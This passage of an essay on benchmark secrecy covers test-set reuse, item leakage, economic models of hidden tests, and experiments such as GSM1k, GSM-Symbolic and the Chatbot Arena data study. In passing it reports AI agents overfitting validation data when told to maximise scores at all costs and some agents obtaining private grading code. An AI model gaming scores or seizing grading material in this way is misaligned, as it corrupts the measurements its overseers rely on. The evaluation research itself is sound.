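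This is good evidence about people trying to build a good model, but weaker evidence about people who want a good score, because Kaggle awards prizes based on the private score and competitors gain nothing by inflating the public one. Kaggle also limits how often competitors may submit.

More recent experiments support this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and tuned them on the test set, which textbooks forbid. In each run they tried 30 random configurations, picked the one with the best test score, and compared it with the one they would have picked using separate validation data. Picking by test score inflated the scores on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard image task, the test-set choice brought no gain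 in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. The ranking of the models barely changed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for tuning on validation data, with no overtuning in about 60 per cent of runs. Both are fairly gentle tests, because a developer choosing among 30 ready-made configurations has far less freedom than one who can submit any of the 2^1,000 possible answer sheets.

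AI research agents are a harder test, since they can submit hundreds of models and react to every score. Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's Claude do this on eight datasets, and the agents did not overfit. They also did as well with the one-bit Ladder as with full scores. The researchers' explanation is that good strategies are short. They gave a fresh agent no access to the validation data and only a 32-token description of a strategy, which is too short to list the quirks of particular test items. The fresh agent matched the original in 38 of 41 cases.

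The same agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result. The researchers changed the prompt and the access together, and for several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. But it suggests that a tester should worry more about the items leaking than about reporting scores on them.

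The number of possible answers also matters, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines it as one reason why reusing a test appears to cause less overfitting in practice than theory suggests. In a yes/no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with a thousand options it reveals almost nothing. None of this settles what would happen with a determined developer, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters the weakness they found.

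### Losing the items through access

A tester who runs a company's model through the company's online interface sends every item to the company's servers. The company then has the questions, though not the answers, and the tester has only the company's promise not to keep them. For this reason ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, calls one of its hidden sets "semi-private". Running the model on the tester's machines avoids the problem, but the company then has to hand over the model, which is usually its most valuable secret.

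Test items can also leak through the people who have access to them. Question writers, graders and engineers need to see the items to do their jobs, and a funder may ask to see what it paid for, which creates a conflict of interest if the funder also builds models. If 50 people have access and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an item out, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent within a year and 92 per cent within five years. The system under test can cause a leak too. According to OpenAI, some of its agents obtained private grading code in July 2026.

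Testers can sometimes detect a leak from the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check on "base" models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. When the researchers counted every recited item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

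HumanEval has been public for years, so that case involved no secret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also checked whether a model knew grading rules that it should not have known. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The automatic grader checks that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention the ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four ranges correctly. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and an earlier version, Kimi K3, did so in one. The model is unlikely to have guessed all four ranges, but the result doesn't show how the rules got into the training data. A model may also have seen test items without reciting any of them.

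### Learning the distribution from samples

A tester who discovers that items have leaked can replace them. Losing the distribution is harder to notice because it often happens through items the tester released on purpose. Testers publish old items so that developers can practise, those who lose can appeal and critics can check the grading, and each published item is a draw from G.

A simple formula estimates how much of G a developer has yet to see. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the past items into families, such as "a fixed cartel with long delays", and count the families that have appeared exactly once. Then

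chance that the next item belongs to an unseen family ≈ families seen exactly once / items seen

If 25 scenario families appeared exactly once in 500 past scenarios, the next scenario has about a 25/500, or 5 per cent, chance of belonging to a new family. The estimate comes from treating each past scenario in turn as if it were the next one. For 25 of the 500, the family would have been new to someone who had seen the other 499.

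A developer with those 500 scenarios can therefore practise on families that make up about 95 per cent of the next test. In a test of 400 items, around 20 would be unfamiliar, and an agent that failed all of them would lose about 5 percentage points. The first scenarios published reveal the most about G. If the test had 167 equally common families, the unseen share would be 74 per cent after 50 published scenarios and 5 per cent after 500. The unseen share falls more slowly if G contains many rare families. The tester can do this calculation before publishing to decide how many items to release.

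The estimate has a standard error of at least one percentage point here, and it assumes that the tester drew the items independently from the same G. If the tester changed the simulator's settings last year, the developer can learn little about the next test from older items. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the items. If "any market with a cartel" is one family, few families will look new, even though a cartel that forms halfway through a run might require quite different behaviour. The formula gives the probability of the unseen families but does not identify them.

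Developers can learn about G even if the tester publishes nothing, because the tester wants G to resemble the target distribution T. Anyone who studies real markets will learn most of what a good market test contains. The tester's simplifications and mistakes, which make G differ from T, are mainly what remains secret, and distribution-level tuning exploits them.

### Keeping secret what is cheap to replace

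Cryptographers have long planned for the loss of secrets. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the machinery, and that its users should be able to change the key at will. Modern cryptographers follow *Kerckhoffs's principle* by publishing their algorithms and hiding only the keys. Any secret may leak, and the principle makes recovery easier because an army can replace a key much faster than a cipher.

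The seed of a test generator is like a cryptographic key. If the market tester's seed leaks, the tester can pick another in a second, and the stolen items become useless. If developers learn how to exploit the generator itself, the tester has to redesign it, check it again and give up comparisons with earlier scores. Trashchenkov's power-systems benchmark follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely by making its mechanism public and keeping its seed private.

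But the analogy with ciphers fails when a developer can benefit from knowing the distribution alone. A good cipher is unreadable without the key, even to someone who knows how it works. A developer who knows the market simulator but not the seed can still build the agent that checks each seller only once, and its score would stay inflated with any seed.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on a secret generator, since a generator is hard to replace and its samples gradually reveal it anyway. But the principle doesn't show that publishing the generator is harmless, because the harm depends on how closely G matches T.

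A tester can make the key bigger by hiding the simulator's settings as well as the seed and changing both each round. Samples from earlier rounds then become less informative, and new settings are easy to make if they are numbers in a file. This helps against developers who specialise in whatever was common in the last round. Like the meta-generalized method, it can't help with anything the simulator can't produce, and a developer who notices such a gap can use it in every later round.

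## Economic models of when hiding a test helps and when it backfires

Preparing for a test takes time and money, and a developer who doesn't know what a test will contain may prepare for everything or for nothing. Economists have modelled this choice for students, employees, banks and loan applicants. In their models, the tester decides what to disclose and the test-taker then decides how much effort to make and where to direct it, so secrecy can make behaviour better or worse.

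### Hiding which topics an exam covers

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps. Police can watch only a few stretches of road. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere, provided that the fine and the chance of a patrol are high enough. Otherwise, drivers speed everywhere, and announcing the locations would at least slow them down on the patrolled stretches.

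Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers one, which the teacher picks at random. A pass is worth 100 units of effort to the student, and learning a topic takes 6 units.

- If the teacher announces the topic, the student learns that one and ignores the other nine.
- If the teacher hides it, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up and is worth 10 units on average. That is more than the 6 it costs, so the student learns all ten.

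For a student who needs 15 units per topic, the results are different. Under secrecy each topic is still worth only 10, so this student learns nothing. With an announcement, they learn one topic. In general, hiding the topics works if

cost of learning a topic < value of a pass × (topics on the exam / topics in the course)

In a class of 30, secrecy produces more total learning if at least four students are of the quicker type. Four such students learn 40 topics between them, while an announcement would lead to only 30 across the whole class. But the other 26 students learn nothing under secrecy. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to people for whom learning takes more effort. The teacher could also double the value of a pass, which would make each hidden topic worth 20.

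Students give up completely in this example only because every topic takes the same effort to learn. If the first topic took 3 units of effort, the next 6, then 9, 12 and so on, a student would learn three topics when the test is secret.

The result depends on the exam being too short to cover the course. If the exam covered all ten topics, even the slower student would have a reason to learn each of them without anything being hidden. This limit on length matters less for automated tests, because a tester who can run thousands of simulated markets can include every kind the simulator can produce.

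The teacher hides only the test items. The students know the ten topics and how likely each one is, so they know the test distribution G. This is like publishing a generator with its settings but withholding the seed.

### Hiding how much each task counts

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite Bentham and work out when a similar idea works for incentive pay.

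In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. One task is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. If the employer announces equal pay for both, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve the problem, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts, each with extra pay for a different task, doesn't help, because the worker will choose the one that pays extra for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with performance, no menu of published contracts can get both types of worker to do some of each task.

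The employer can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task counts for more, and keep the result secret until the work is finished. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of each task as insurance. If only the task that the coin selects earns any pay, the difference in effort between the two tasks is

effort on the easy task − effort on the hard task = ln(λ) / (rβ)

where λ is how many times more costly the hard task is, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and β is the rate of pay. The formula holds as long as the worker does some of both.

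Suppose the hard task is 1.2 times as costly and β is 22. If a published scheme pays equally for both tasks and is set to draw out the same overall effort as the coin toss, the worker spends 10 hours on the easy task and none on the hard one. With the coin toss, a worker with r = 0.002 spends 6.8 hours on the easy task and 2.7 on the hard one. With r = 0.02, the hours are 4.8 and 4.4. A worker with r = 0.0005 hardly minds the risk and ignores the hard task, as under the published scheme.

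The employer must pay the worker higher wages to make up for the risk, which isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues show that a published scheme is better if the employer knows which task is easy, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. They prove that secrecy is better in some extreme cases, such as when the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other.

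They also concede that a published contract could in principle get the same effort for lower pay if it were complicated enough, but argue that workers would struggle to understand it. That objection is weaker for software companies. A tester could publish a rule that scores an agent by its result in the kind of market where it does worst. The developer would then have a reason to work on every kind of market, without secrecy.

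The employer in this model hides the weights in a scoring rule. When an AI test reports an average, each kind of case is weighted by its share of the items, so hiding the weights means hiding G while everyone knows what the generator can produce. The tester must choose the shares once for the whole test. If each of 400 market items has an independent 50 per cent chance of being calm, the share of calm markets will almost certainly be between 45 and 55 per cent, and the developer faces little uncertainty about the weights. If the tester instead tosses one coin to choose between 90 per cent calm and 10 per cent calm, the developer has a good reason to prepare for both.

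### Hiding the model that scores a bank

In a bank stress test, a regulator uses a model to estimate how a bank's investments would fare in a crisis. The US Federal Reserve, for example, must decide how much of its models to show the banks. Leitner and Williams (2023) found in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that keeping the models secret prevents one problem but can create another.

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe portfolio and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky portfolio would do in a crisis, but the regulator's own model gives only a rough estimate. The bank also likes risk more than society does. The safe portfolio always passes the test, and the risky one passes if the estimate is above a pass mark. If the risky portfolio fails, the bank must switch to the safe one and bear a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

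If the regulator reveals the estimate, the bank takes the risk whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the portfolio is bad. This is the gaming that regulators fear. If the regulator hides the estimate, a bank with probability p of passing takes the risk only if

p × (gain from passing) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of failing)

A bad portfolio is less likely to pass, so the bank now has a reason to use what it knows when choosing a portfolio. But if the test is strict or failure is expensive, the bank also avoids good portfolios, including those that would finance useful lending.

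A small example shows both effects. Half of the risky portfolios are good and half are bad. For a good one, the model's estimate is high with probability 0.6, medium with 0.2 and low with 0.2. For a bad one, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A strict test passes only high estimates, and an easy test also passes medium ones. Any risky portfolio that passes earns the bank 1, and a good one that passes is also worth 1 to society. The table gives society's average gain per bank.

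| Regulator's policy | Failing costs the bank 2; a bad portfolio that passes costs society 2 | Failing costs the bank 0.5; a bad portfolio that passes costs society 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate, strict test | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Reveal the estimate, easy test | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Hide the estimate, strict test | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Hide the estimate, easy test | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Reveal only whether the estimate is high, easy test | 0.10 | 0.34 |

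If failing costs a bank 2, it invests only when it has at least a two in three chance of passing. Under a strict secret test, even a good portfolio passes only 60 per cent of the time, so no bank invests. Under an easy secret test, good portfolios pass 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent, so banks invest only in good ones and no bad portfolios get through. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely, complete secrecy always beats complete disclosure.

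*Partial disclosure* can be better still when failing costs banks little. If the cost is 0.5, a one in three chance of passing is enough for a bank to invest, so an easy secret test no longer deters bad portfolios. A strict secret test does, but it also fails 40 per cent of good ones. The regulator can keep the easy test and tell banks only whether its estimate is high. A bank told "high" knows it will pass and may exploit this. After "not high", a bad portfolio has only a 25 per cent chance of passing and a good one has 50 per cent, so only banks with good portfolios still invest. Some gaming remains, but the regulator approves more good portfolios than under a strict test. According to Leitner and Williams, some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

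A *cutoff rule* reveals only whether the estimate is above or below a single threshold. It is the best rule if every message must cover an unbroken range of estimates. A regulator who can group estimates in any way may do better with a *single-peaked* rule. Under such a rule, each message amounts to advice on how good a portfolio must be before the bank takes the risk. This standard rises as the estimate approaches the pass mark from below, peaks around it, and falls above it. The most encouraging message therefore covers the very best estimates and some of the very worst, so a bank that receives it cannot be sure of passing and still takes some care.

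The argument for complete secrecy depends on the regulator being free to lower the pass mark. If the law required the strict test in the left-hand column, secrecy would achieve nothing, and revealing the estimate would be worth 0.10. Warning only the banks with low estimates would be worth 0.30, because the others could then be confident enough to invest in good portfolios.

A single pass mark also works poorly when banks differ greatly. Leitner and Williams consider an extreme case where half the banks don't care about failing and the other half dread it. Under secrecy, the careless half take every risk and the fearful half take none, so the regulator gets only half the benefit it would get by revealing the estimates and keeping the same pass mark. Disclosure is then better if the model is informative enough.

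In the model, secrecy can deter useful behaviour, but the model does not estimate how often it does. Leitner and Williams cite research suggesting that uncertainty about the regulation of certain US mortgages led banks to lend less. That research concerns unsettled rules, which may affect banks differently from a settled rule that the regulator keeps secret. The best policy also depends on what banks can learn from the regulator's models. In Zhao (2023), where these models may help banks understand their own assets, the regulator should disclose them when the assessment rule is more likely to encourage manipulation, and keep them secret otherwise.

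A hidden scoring rule in an AI test could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer is considering letting its buying agent bargain with sellers, which would save customers money. If the developer doesn't know whether the tester counts hard bargaining as skill or misconduct, it may leave the feature out. A lower pass mark would make the developer less afraid to include it, but only in a pass/fail test. On a leaderboard, the developer has to beat its rivals, and the tester can't make that easier for everyone.

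### Wrong guesses about a hidden rule

People also respond to a secret rule by trying to guess it. *Strategic classification* is the study of rules for judging people who can change how they appear, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to improve their credit scores. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a lender that designs a rule to withstand such changes and then hides it, so applicants try to infer the rule from the results of people they know.

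Small mistakes in applicants' guesses can have large effects. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those with at least 50 would repay a loan. Anyone can add up to 20 points with cosmetic changes, and will do so if they expect it to get them a loan, so the lender sets the bar at 70. If the lender publishes the bar, everyone with 50 or more can reach it and everyone else stays below, so the lender makes no mistakes.

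Now the lender hides the bar, and applicants guess that it is 68, which is two points too low. Those with scores from 48 to 68 raise them to 68 and stop, and those between 68 and 70 think they have already done enough. The lender rejects both groups, including every qualified applicant from 50 to 70, who make up a fifth of all applicants. If applicants had guessed 72 instead, the lender would have lost only the 2 per cent with scores from 50 to 52, who would have thought the bar was out of reach.

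Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the lender's error rate the *price of opacity*. They prove that everyone whose result changes because of a wrong guess is someone the lender would have accepted under a published rule. Rejecting such a person is an improvement only if accepting them would have been a mistake, which limits how much the lender can gain:

price of opacity ≥ share of people whose result changes − 2 × error rate under the published rule

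In the example, the loss from secrecy is 20 percentage points. In a simulation with a similar set-up, it was about 50 points when applicants had seen very few decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, even though their guesses were nearly correct by then. Another experiment used 20,222 real loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, and simulated how applicants would react. The loss there was about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

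The lender does badly because it sets the bar as if people knew where it was, then hides it from them. If it could predict their guesses, it could adjust the bar, and Ghalme and colleagues show that it could then learn a good rule despite the secrecy. The price of opacity can even be negative if the guesses happen to correct the lender's own mistakes. So these results show that hiding a rule designed to be public can backfire, but they don't show that every hidden rule does.

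In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) found that a judge can do best by revealing part of the classification rule. In their model, the judge may leave out information but may not lie. One of their examples is a technology firm that tells job candidates it will ask about lists and binary trees, without giving them the questions.

The exam with ten topics shows why this can work. Suppose the examiner now wants qualified candidates to pass and unqualified ones to fail. A pass is worth 100 units to everyone, and preparing a topic takes effort equal to 15 units for a qualified candidate and 40 for an unqualified one. If the topic is secret, preparing any one topic is worth 10 units on average, so nobody prepares. If the examiner announces the topic, everybody prepares. With a shortlist of four, the average rises to 25 units, so only the qualified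 candidates prepare. Any shortlist of three to six topics has this effect. The examiner must know roughly how much effort preparation takes for each group, and even then the best disclosure can be hard to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, although they solve it when people consider every rule in a range equally likely.

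### Developers with unlimited practice items

The loan applicants and the bank in these models face uncertainty that they cannot easily remove. A developer who has the test's generator, however, can run millions of practice items and score its own agent. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million practice items are enough for the developer to estimate the agent's average on G to within 0.14 points. If the test has 400 fresh items, the only uncertainty left is which items are drawn, and an agent whose average is 7 points above the pass mark is almost certain to pass. Hiding the items therefore doesn't discourage gaming or deter useful features. To make the developer cautious in the way Leitner and Williams describe, the tester would have to hide the scoring rule, the test distribution or the generator itself.

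Unlimited practice also changes Lazear's problem. A developer who can practise cheaply will not give up, and will prepare for everything the generator can produce. Skills that cannot be practised in the simulator remain expensive. Suppose a secret test covers ten kinds of market, and preparing for each is worth 10 units to the developer. Seven cost 1 unit each to prepare for, because the developer can simulate them, and the other three cost 50 each because they require records of real sales. The developer will prepare only for the seven. Secrecy alone can't make the other three worth the expense, so the tester would have to raise the reward or include those markets more often, and tell developers about the change.

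If the tester publishes the generator but hides the scoring rule, the developer can produce unlimited practice items but can't reliably mark them. Wrong guesses about the rule, like those Ghalme and colleagues studied, could then persist, though each published score would help the developer correct them. The insurance motive that Ederer and colleagues describe also becomes less certain, because a large company that enters many tests can treat one bad result as a minor loss, while a small one that needs a particular certificate to sell its product can't.

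Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated how AI companies might respond to hidden benchmarks. The six simulated companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Each benchmark gives different weights to six abilities, such as coding, reasoning and safety, and customers need a different mix. The companies start with a rough idea of the weights and revise it whenever a score differs from what they predicted.

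Dave and colleagues used a simulation to compare public benchmarks with private ones that withheld both the items and the weights. On most benchmarks, privacy narrowed the gap between a company's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best. On a few, it widened the gap, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, and acknowledge that the gap partly reflects how they built it. The results suggest that a tester who hides the weights should still check them against what customers need, since companies will gradually learn the weights from their scores and adapt to them.

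## Experiments with new test items and with training on the test distribution

An experimenter can measure item-level tuning by keeping the test distribution fixed, replacing the items and seeing how far the scores fall. They can measure distribution-level tuning by training a model on one distribution and comparing its gain on new items from that distribution with its gain on other tasks. Researchers have run both experiments on language models, often with school mathematics or logic puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

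### New problems to match an old test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models got more than 95 per cent of the test problems right, but the problems had been public for three years, and nobody knew how much of that success came from memorisation. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a matching test called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

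Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote others that took the same number. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

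The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

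The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new test. For a model that scores around 80 per cent, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points between two tests of this size, so a small drop in one model means little. But nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models, of all sizes, did worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop. Memorisation accounted for only a small part of the affected models' scores. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

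If leaked items caused the drops, the affected models should assign unusually high probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between this probability and the size of the drop. But the Llemma models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. One version of Mistral had among the largest drops, although it did not assign especially high probability to the GSM8K text. The researchers suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

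GSM1k would reliably expose only one of those two practices, releasing the version with the best GSM8K score. This is item-level tuning, because some of that version's lead comes from luck with the particular problems, which would not carry over to new ones. Training on similar problems would mostly raise scores on both tests, because GSM1k's annotators imitated GSM8K's style. A model that could solve only problems in this style would therefore do well on both.

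Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95 per cent. They had to send the questions to the companies that run closed models, so they held back a few problems in case of a leak. A promised release date reduces one drawback of secrecy, because outsiders will eventually be able to check the items.

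### The same problems with different numbers

Altering existing problems takes much less work. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers while the steps of the solution stayed the same. The program made 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 tests of 100 problems, and the researchers ran 25 models on them. They also made versions with an added remark that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

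| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had trained on GSM8K's test problems. If each model were independently equally likely to do better on either version, a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than a typical altered version, most of the models would have benefited together. The altered problems do have more three-digit answers, but this probably matters little, since Gemma2-9B-it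 made almost as few calculation errors on them as on the originals.

Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected to the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated a model's score on the 100 original problems as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 altered tests differed from it. That average is so precise that a one-point difference can count as significant. But the original problems are also a sample, and when Ivanova and colleagues treated them as one, the differences were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver that has understood a problem should get every version right, not just a certain percentage of them.

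The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more than the new numbers did. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five, although small kiwis still count toward the total. GPT-4o scored 32 points lower with such remarks than with new names and numbers alone. When given eight solved examples that contained irrelevant remarks, Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

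GSM8K problems normally include only the information needed to solve them, so a model can do well by using every number in the problem. Testing on any number of new problems from the same distribution would not expose a model's reliance on this shortcut. The lack of irrelevant remarks is a coverage gap in GSM8K, and the models failed on problems with such remarks whether or not anyone had tuned the models to the test.

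Later generators vary the difficulty as well as the numbers. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 40 generators of maths problems to test four leading models of early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini). Each model got 100 new problems at each level of difficulty. All four did well on the easiest problems, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. On the hard settings of Reasoning Gym, the library of over 100 generators described earlier, o3-mini scored 63.5 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5 per cent (Stojanovski and colleagues). Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 72 points on tasks about computer code and by 26 on algorithmic tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

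Such falls show how much a score depends on the settings. A developer who has a public generator but not the tester's settings may not know whether a model will score 30 per cent or 90. The falls are not evidence of tuning, since a model without special preparation would also do worse on harder problems.

### Training on other people's questions

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models on items that its visitors supply. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Companies cannot memorise prompts before visitors write them, but companies with models in the Arena can collect the prompts and learn what visitors tend to ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30 per cent.

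To estimate how much training on Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training mixture. Each copy then answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a test that the Arena's organisers had compiled from visitors' prompts. GPT-4o, in place of human voters, compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

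| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 23.5 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 42.7 per cent | 64.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 49.9 per cent | 65.9 per cent |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the share of wins but did not improve the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena.

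Some of the gain could still come from having seen specific test items, because visitors repeat prompts. About 9 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 were submitted again the next month in the same or nearly the same form. If the training data also contained near-copies of 9 per cent of the ArenaHard prompts, and each near-copy turned a loss into a win, they would explain only 9 of the 26 points.

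Whether the remaining gain is misleading is less clear. MMLU consists of exam questions, so it is a poor measure of how well a chatbot answers customers. A model that has practised on real people's prompts may well serve similar people better, in which case the gain is not overfitting. But Arena visitors are not typical customers. Many are software developers, and the site cuts off prompts at 12,000 characters. In one sample of 33,000 prompts, dozens were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The model's share of wins on prompts from some other group of users would help answer the question, but that measurement is missing.

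The experiment also used only one training run per mixture, and its lead researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. If the training data included other companies' winning answers, the model may have improved partly by learning from better answers, not only by seeing the questions. However, Singh and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because they did not try to find the best mixture or training settings.

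A company can get more prompts by entering more models. When the researchers entered three private variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Recent prompts are especially useful because the distribution changes. For instance, the proportion of prompts in Russian grew from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024.

Extra entries also give a company more chances at a lucky score, which is a form of item-level tuning. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. At the time, the Arena let some companies test privately and publish only their best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to Llama 4's release.

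### Practising on a generator

Researchers can use a generator to control exactly which problems a model is trained on. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 generated problems at a time, rewarding correct answers. They then tested it on new problems of the same kind and on related problems left out of training.

Practice on easy problems improved performance on harder ones much more in some skills than in others. In logic puzzles that involve matching people to houses from a list of clues, the model started at about 30 per cent, and practice on easy puzzles added 61 points on new easy puzzles and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, practice added 31 points on new easy problems but only 8 on harder ones. In finding the greatest common divisor of several numbers, practice on the two easiest levels raised accuracy from 6 to 10 per cent on the third level, but accuracy on the fifth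 stayed at 3 per cent.

The model got better at most skills that it practised separately, and improved by almost 70 points at counting shapes in rotated polygons. But it usually gained about 6 points or less on problems that required two of these skills together. After practising greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, for example, it was no better at problems that needed both.

Another part of the study tested the model on problems that looked like the training problems but needed a different method. After training, the model mostly scored close to zero on them. The exception was matrix rank, the task of finding how many rows of a table of numbers are independent of each other. On this task, training raised accuracy by 56 points on new problems like those in training, but lowered it from 70 to 40 per cent on problems that needed a different method.

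This resembles the market agent that learned to check each seller only once. Suppose that a share w of the matrix problems in the target distribution need the different method. Practice then changes the model's average in use by

56 × (1 − w) − 30 × w points

The model improves overall as long as w is below 65 per cent. If w is 30 per cent, it improves by 30 points in use, but its score on new items from the practised generator rises by 56. Knowing the generator would then inflate the measured improvement without making the model worse overall. These figures come from only one of seven tasks, and on the others the model had little ability to lose.

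Mirzadeh and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They made GSM8K problems harder by adding an extra condition, such as a lower price per minute late in a phone call, and trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated examples. The model improved slightly on new problems that had one extra condition and came from templates outside the training set, but it got worse on problems with two extra conditions.

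Stojanovski and colleagues found more transfer in Reasoning Gym. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category of generators and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 24 to 53 per cent and its geometry score from 1 to 23 per cent. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, but training on algebra or games lowered its scores on puzzles modelled on the ARC contests by about 2 points. Some of the gains may come from learning to format answers so that the checking program accepts them, which would help with every generator in the library.

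When the researchers instead held back one task from a practised category, the gains ranged from 2 points in cognition to 12 in algebra. Each of those tests had 50 problems, so 2 points equal one problem.

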